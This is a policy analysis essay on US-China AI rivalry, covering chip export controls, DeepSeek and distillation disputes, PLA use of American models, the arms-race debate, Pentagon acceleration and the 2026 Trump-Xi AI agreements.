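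The current interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies to data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes. Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to such a centre if they know it will provide those companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Based on Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip provides just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

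Most controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have reached China.

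BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau may have been distancing itself from the rule, though it did not explain in its announcement why others had written it.

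### What DeepSeek was evidence for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and coding and seemed to have needed far less compute. Defense One's *How DeepSeek changed the future of AI* (2025) used the commission's language to explain why this mattered. For anyone who believed, as Schmidt and Work had written, that the United States "must win the AI competition", DeepSeek was "a big deal". But the article puts less weight on the race than this suggests, and ends by arguing that the larger consequence was for people and public institutions that wanted their own AI without depending on a big technology company.

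Defense One also repeated, without giving evidence, a claim by Alex Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, that China had obtained roughly 50,000 H100s despite the controls. Even if the number was right, it would not show how many of the chips DeepSeek had. Nvidia's spokesperson did not address the claim directly. He praised DeepSeek as an example of "test-time scaling", in which a model uses more compute while working out an answer, and said developers could do this with chips that were "fully export-control compliant". He added that running such models takes significant numbers of Nvidia's chips, a point that also promoted the company's products.

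According to the article, smaller models could help American troops, who often lack the power or connections to reach a large data centre, because they could run them on the spot. Ritwik Gupta, a doctoral student at Berkeley, cautioned that R1 was "still a big model", with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek had made the small versions by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, both existing models, on R1's outputs. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought models of this general kind were too error-prone for combat.

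People drew opposite lessons about export controls from R1. The data scientist Drew Breunig told Defense One that poorer competitors are forced to get creative and eventually win. On that view, the controls pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient, which made the controls less effective. Nury Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, blamed loopholes in the controls for China's rapid advances.

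DeepSeek's account of its hardware supports Turkel on one point. Its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, lists 2,048 H800s, slower chips that Nvidia made for China after the first rules of October 2022 and that Washington restricted a year later. R1 therefore doesn't show what a company would have achieved if the first rules had worked as intended.

A shortage of chips may still have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to economise, but it can't be the whole explanation for R1. Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab noted that American academics were short of compute too, and no university had produced a comparable model. Efficiency also doesn't cancel an advantage in chips, because a company with more of them can use the same published methods on a larger scale.

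### The distillation warning

OpenAI complained instead that DeepSeek had essentially distilled its models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to another AI model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model to produce answers similar to the useful ones. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude model through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation.

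The headline of Defense One's story on Kratsios's memo, *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), was stronger than the accusation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios accused "mostly China-based actors" of using proxy accounts and tricking models into exposing proprietary information. That wording leaves open whether the Chinese state directed them. "Steal" also suggests that someone copied the models themselves. The memo, as Defense One quoted it, says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

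The memo promised to share information with American companies, develop good practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A bill that a House committee had advanced the day before went further. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

In Defense One's *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China* (2026), the call comes from a single advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose executive director, Eric Gastfriend, had written to Kratsios asking for the halt. The article also quotes two industry executives about the growing threat, but neither asked for a halt. It also reports that no H200s had reached China, so a halt would have changed little at the time.

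Gastfriend argued that China cannot use American models' outputs effectively without advanced chips. This is partly right, since a developer needs compute to train and run the distilled model. But the American company's data centres generate the answers used for training, and the resulting model can be small. Distillation therefore appeals most to developers who are short of chips, and stricter chip controls would make it more attractive. Neither of Defense One's two stories included a Chinese response.

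### American technology in Chinese military projects

Better evidence of military use had appeared a few days earlier in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In PLA procurement records that CSET had been studying, they found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to help model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics. A 2024 request was for time on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

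Huang had said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some units wanted them anyway, although McFaul and Bresnick note that many requests require Chinese technology. They can't tell from the requests how much American hardware the PLA uses. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a leading model, and if a unit rented that many abroad, the rental would be well below the new remote-access threshold, though other rules on military customers might still apply.

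The indirect route is probably more important. PLA units have asked for systems built on commercial models, many of them trained on American-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, analyze flight paths and compare images, and another wanted a DeepSeek model to command a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that slowing China's commercial developers would also slow the PLA. This is persuasive for tasks that need the best models, but translating documents may not need them.

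Chip controls also don't restrict models that anyone can download. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to use "DeepSeek-70B", probably the version that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. If so, the PLA was asking for an American model that a Chinese company had retrained.

In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. The unit's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to produce a system that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry,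 researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for monitoring social media.

These cases show that military-linked researchers used American models, but neither model was near the frontier by 2026. Other examples in the story are weaker evidence of dependence on the United States. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences did much the same for target recognition. As Reuters describes them, neither project involved an American model. Distillation is also a routine way to fit a large model onto a small device.

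### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

In September 2026 American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model this way. The Chinese government had also accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said American firms had used similar practices.

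Chinese officials had taken a milder line in private. AsiaOne reported that they defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but that does not answer Anthropic's complaint about fraudulent accounts, or change the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

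Some Chinese researchers have openly described their use of American models. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The team warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Reuters found that the Chinese government, in its documents, encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models for it.

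An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously. Reuters's documents show that distillation is widespread but don't measure how much it improved China's leading models, so they can't settle the question. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results.

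## The dispute over calling it an arms race, 2019 to 2026

Chip controls and PLA purchases look more urgent to anyone who believes the two countries are in an arms race. In December 2019, a month after the commission sent Congress an interim report, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) called that description "both wrong and counterproductive". Alexander Pascal was a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Tim Hwang had led Google's public policy work on AI. They were answering, among others, Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who had said in a debate that America was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

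Pascal and Hwang asked what the two countries were supposed to be racing towards. Machine learning is a collection of methods for tasks as different as recognising objects and composing symphonies, and they couldn't see what it would mean for a country to win at it. They also denied that AI was a strategic weapon. They expected it to bring only incremental improvements to drones, existing weapons and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future.

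They disagreed with the commissioners less than their title suggests. They wanted the United States to stay ahead in military and intelligence uses of AI, and they thought readers had neglected parts of the interim report, such as its call for official talks with China and Russia on nuclear command, military AI and safety. Their question about winning still has no agreed answer, but their expectation of small improvements now looks less accurate. In August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials were testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model could break into highly protected foreign networks, which would be a much larger advance than a drone upgrade.

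### What would count as an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had interviewed Schmidt in 2017, tested the phrase against a scholarly definition. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used one that Michael Wallace had published in 1979. It has four conditions:

- The military spending of two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time.
- Military competition causes the growth, and domestic forces unrelated to the rivalry do not.
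- The countries' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable.

Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The standard examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear forces.

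Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions but did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre rounded this to 1 percent and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He added that the Joint Strike Fighter was the real priority.

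Wallace's threshold is about growth, and AI spending could grow very fast while remaining a small percentage of the budget. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31 percent a year before inflation, well over the threshold. Had the Pentagon met the commission's target of $8 billion a year by 2025, its AI spending would have grown by at least 40 percent a year and still taken only about 1 percent of its budget.

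Scharre could reply that Wallace meant total military spending, so growth in one small category doesn't count. That is a fair reading of the definition, though it doesn't fit the Anglo-German example well, because that was a race in warships.

Total spending has since jumped too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, puts the defence budget for fiscal 2026 at $1 trillion, more than 13 percent above the year before, which is close to Wallace's threshold after inflation. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, and the definition also requires a matching Chinese surge and proof that the rivalry caused both. Most of the extra money could have gone on things other than AI.

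The 1 percent figure is reasonable for 2020 but a poor basis for claims about 2026, when the AI share is harder to estimate. Scharre noted that the Pentagon had no good figure of its own, and existing estimates differ widely. Bloomberg's $5 billion for 2020 is six times what the Pentagon requested for the following year, presumably because Bloomberg counted more kinds of work. One percent of the current budget would be $10 billion, double the 2020 estimate.

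Scharre was more worried about safety than terminology. He described the situation as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rivals less secure, and they respond in kind. Robert Work had asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad. Each side might automate more than it wanted to just to keep up. Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem with high-speed trading, but they can halt the market when prices move too violently, and nobody can halt a war that way.

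Rivals might also cut corners on testing. Scharre's main example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that a military will cut back on testing, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry makes the problem worse, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor.

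Scharre still wanted the United States to adopt AI, but also to spend more on testing and stop talking about an "AI arms race", since the phrase might encourage other countries to take shortcuts. He praised the commissioners for giving a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons and for recommending better tests.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Robert Work still held in 2022 that this was a competition America must win. His question about Terminators contains the best argument for hurrying: careful testing is little use to an army that has already lost to a faster one. Delay can also lead to deaths when a tool that would have helped soldiers or spared civilians is still in a laboratory.

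Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy on 9 January 2026, when he signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that "speed wins" and that the dangers of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

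Hegseth's ranking is easy to defend for some jobs and hard to defend for others, but the quoted sentence applies it to both. A logistics officer can correct a bad translation or a misplaced order, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

A former senior official made a more specific argument, telling the Inquirer that shutting down the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Officials at the National Security Agency argued that losing it would make weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems much harder to find and repair. This is a good reason to keep the model, but it does little to answer the critics, because the threat to Mythos came from the administration's own ban on Anthropic's products, and Scharre, Pascal and Hwang had all wanted the military to keep using AI.

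Others who favour speed care more about getting soldiers to use AI models than about inventing the best one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide which military wins the race, and that the Pentagon need not choose between fast adoption and responsible use. Scharre largely agrees about adoption. In the podcast interview, he supposed that leading American laboratories were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, then estimated that the American military was at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten. On those numbers, the laboratories' lead "means nothing" on the battlefield.

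The Cipher Brief complained that the Pentagon's budget had not followed its strategy. Since the publication wanted the US to move faster, its complaint supports Scharre's case that AI was never the priority officials said it was. It also said that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while Americans waited for Congress. That overrates the PLA, whose own specialists complain of poor data, weak testing and officers who struggle to make decisions.

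Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half while hurrying to adopt commercial AI models from four companies. She said that proper testing takes much longer than the contracts seemed to allow. This is closer to the danger Scharre described than the Osprey is. But officials may have cut the office to save money, and only evidence of their internal reasoning could show that fear of China played a part.

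### Who promoted the race story

By 2026 critics were asking who benefited from the idea of a race. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, traces American fears to 2017, when China published its national AI plan and technology executives began citing China in Washington. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Wang, whose claim about 50,000 smuggled chips Defense One repeated, later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President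 Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

Transformer includes the commission in this history, noting that some members came from industry and that former staff went on to shape policy. But a financial interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and companies that agree there is a race have used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

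Funding doesn't divide neatly by camp either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND. These are two of the organisations Transformer credits with influencing the Biden administration's approach to China. The same foundation helped pay for Scharre's 2021 article.

Transformer's better evidence is China's stated aims. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised a total of around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. This evidence makes a Chinese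 sprint for AGI look doubtful, but it has little bearing on military AI, which the PLA has pursued openly since at least 2017.

If the companies' lobbying did drive the Pentagon's spending, that would be another reason not to call this an arms race in Wallace's sense, because he excluded growth with purely domestic causes. But the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of competition with China, since China was the lobbyists' main argument.

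Khlaaf's objection applies however "arms race" is defined. In a comment that the AI Now Institute republished, she said that industry and government were using the "arms race" to support the technology industry and "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI. Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, and later The Nation (2026) warned that the Pentagon was discarding its normal controls in the name of staying ahead of China. The two warnings are nearly identical and should count as one piece of criticism. Inkstick wrote that the haste raised "serious questions" about performance and cost, and The Nation later made the stronger claim that it would "almost certainly" produce flawed weapons.

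Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, both law professors, reject the idea of a race, including the economic race that Scharre had accepted. They argue that AI has no finish line like the first Moon landing, and that a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival. Knowledge also spreads, so the leader's progress helps its followers. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors learned from its success which approach to pursue. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

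Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Only a few companies have ever mastered EUV lithography, and stealth aircraft have stayed exclusive for decades, because both require expensive factories and skills that engineers can't learn from a paper. This exception is large because advanced AI also depends on those factories. Their argument is strong against hurrying to release a new model but much weaker against trying to keep an advantage in chips. They also say that a lasting lead would come from chip design, data centres and electricity.

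Arbel and Tokson's argument is less certain for AI systems that improve themselves. If a model could speed up the design of its successor, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to prevent this. They may be right, but this is a forecast, and those who want to race are betting that it is wrong. Arbel and Tokson answer that even if they are wrong, deploying a superintelligent system before anyone can control it would be a race "toward a brick wall".

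### How to measure a lead

Schmidt said in 2017 that China would be "better than us" by 2025, but he didn't specify at what. Whether China is better in late 2026 depends on the measure.

American companies still make the strongest AI models. Their lead is probably best measured in months. DeepSeek took four months to answer OpenAI's o1, although a single pair of models is a rough guide and OpenAI says DeepSeek copied from its outputs. Benchmarks are also a limited measure of national strength, because they test what a model can do but not how many people can afford to run it.

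The American advantage in computing power is larger. Scharre called it "massive" in the podcast interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate should be discounted somewhat, but Chinese developers' continued interest in renting American chips abroad also suggests that China is behind.

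Military use is the most relevant measure but the least certain. The Pentagon launched an AI platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel have used it and have entered tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of roughly 15 to 75 prompts each, which suggests that many people have tried the platform but fewer rely on it. An official's claim that it had cut months of work to days was based on anecdotes.

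The United States has also used AI in a major war. New Kerala's *Pentagon Overhaul* reports that American forces, with extensive help from AI-enabled systems, struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The total doesn't show how much the software contributed or how many of the targets were the right ones. Still, the PLA has no comparable wartime record, and the best public evidence of its progress comes from tenders, exercises and televised tests.

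Schmidt's date for China to overtake the United States was therefore wrong for models and chips, and probably for military use. His prediction that China would "dominate the industries" by 2030 could still come true, even if China doesn't have the best model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. A country could lead in all three even if its laboratories stayed a few months behind.

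### What Trump and Xi agreed

The official talks that Pascal and Hwang had wanted in 2019 made some progress when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to a list from the state news agency Xinhua, published by China Military as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

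ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as light on details. The list doesn't define an AI incident or specify who would answer a call. A channel could still be useful if, for example, a drone collided with a ship at sea and each side needed to know whether the other had meant it.

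The governments' accounts also differed on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that might hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on one point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

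Bessent gave more than one version of this promise. He first applied it to "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a drone choosing a single target on its own, while the last would allow it if a person had ordered the operation, and so would require little change from either military. The agreement is known from his interview, and AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions no written text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

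Transformer had argued that talk of a race was undermining cooperation. The autumn's events only partly support this. Bessent described the agreement and the need to keep America's lead in the same interview, and saw no conflict between them. But the two governments agreed only to a dialogue, a channel and a promise about human involvement, none of which limits what either can build.

### Critics in Defense One

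Defense One has published doubts about military AI, mostly about whether it works and how quickly the Pentagon is adopting it. Its March 2026 news story *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found "scant evidence" that officials were protecting users' judgement as they rushed out tools based on language models. It cited research from the Wharton business school in which people went along with an AI system's answers even when they knew these were wrong. A former senior military official warned that commanders in a long conflict would demand new targets faster and faster. The story does not discuss China.

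Khlaaf appears in Defense One's 2025 article on DeepSeek, but she was speaking to another outlet when she accused companies of using the race to escape scrutiny. Defense One had also reported in 2017 that Schmidt disliked the phrase "arms race," though he was happy to describe a contest.

Defense One has also given prominent space to supporters of the race framing. *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025) reports a warning from Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, that the United States could lose its technological superiority to China unless it developed and deployed AI faster. The headline attributes the "all hands on deck" remark to her. A few articles chosen from nine years of coverage can't establish a general slant, but the critics in these articles dispute that hurrying is safe more often than they dispute that a race exists.

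In December 2025 the publication did interview Scharre, the best-known sceptic of the phrase, for an hour on episode 200 of its podcast. Defense One (2025) titled the episode "Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race", though a title is poor evidence of what a guest said. His employer, CNAS, was no more careful and advertised the interview under the same title in *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025).
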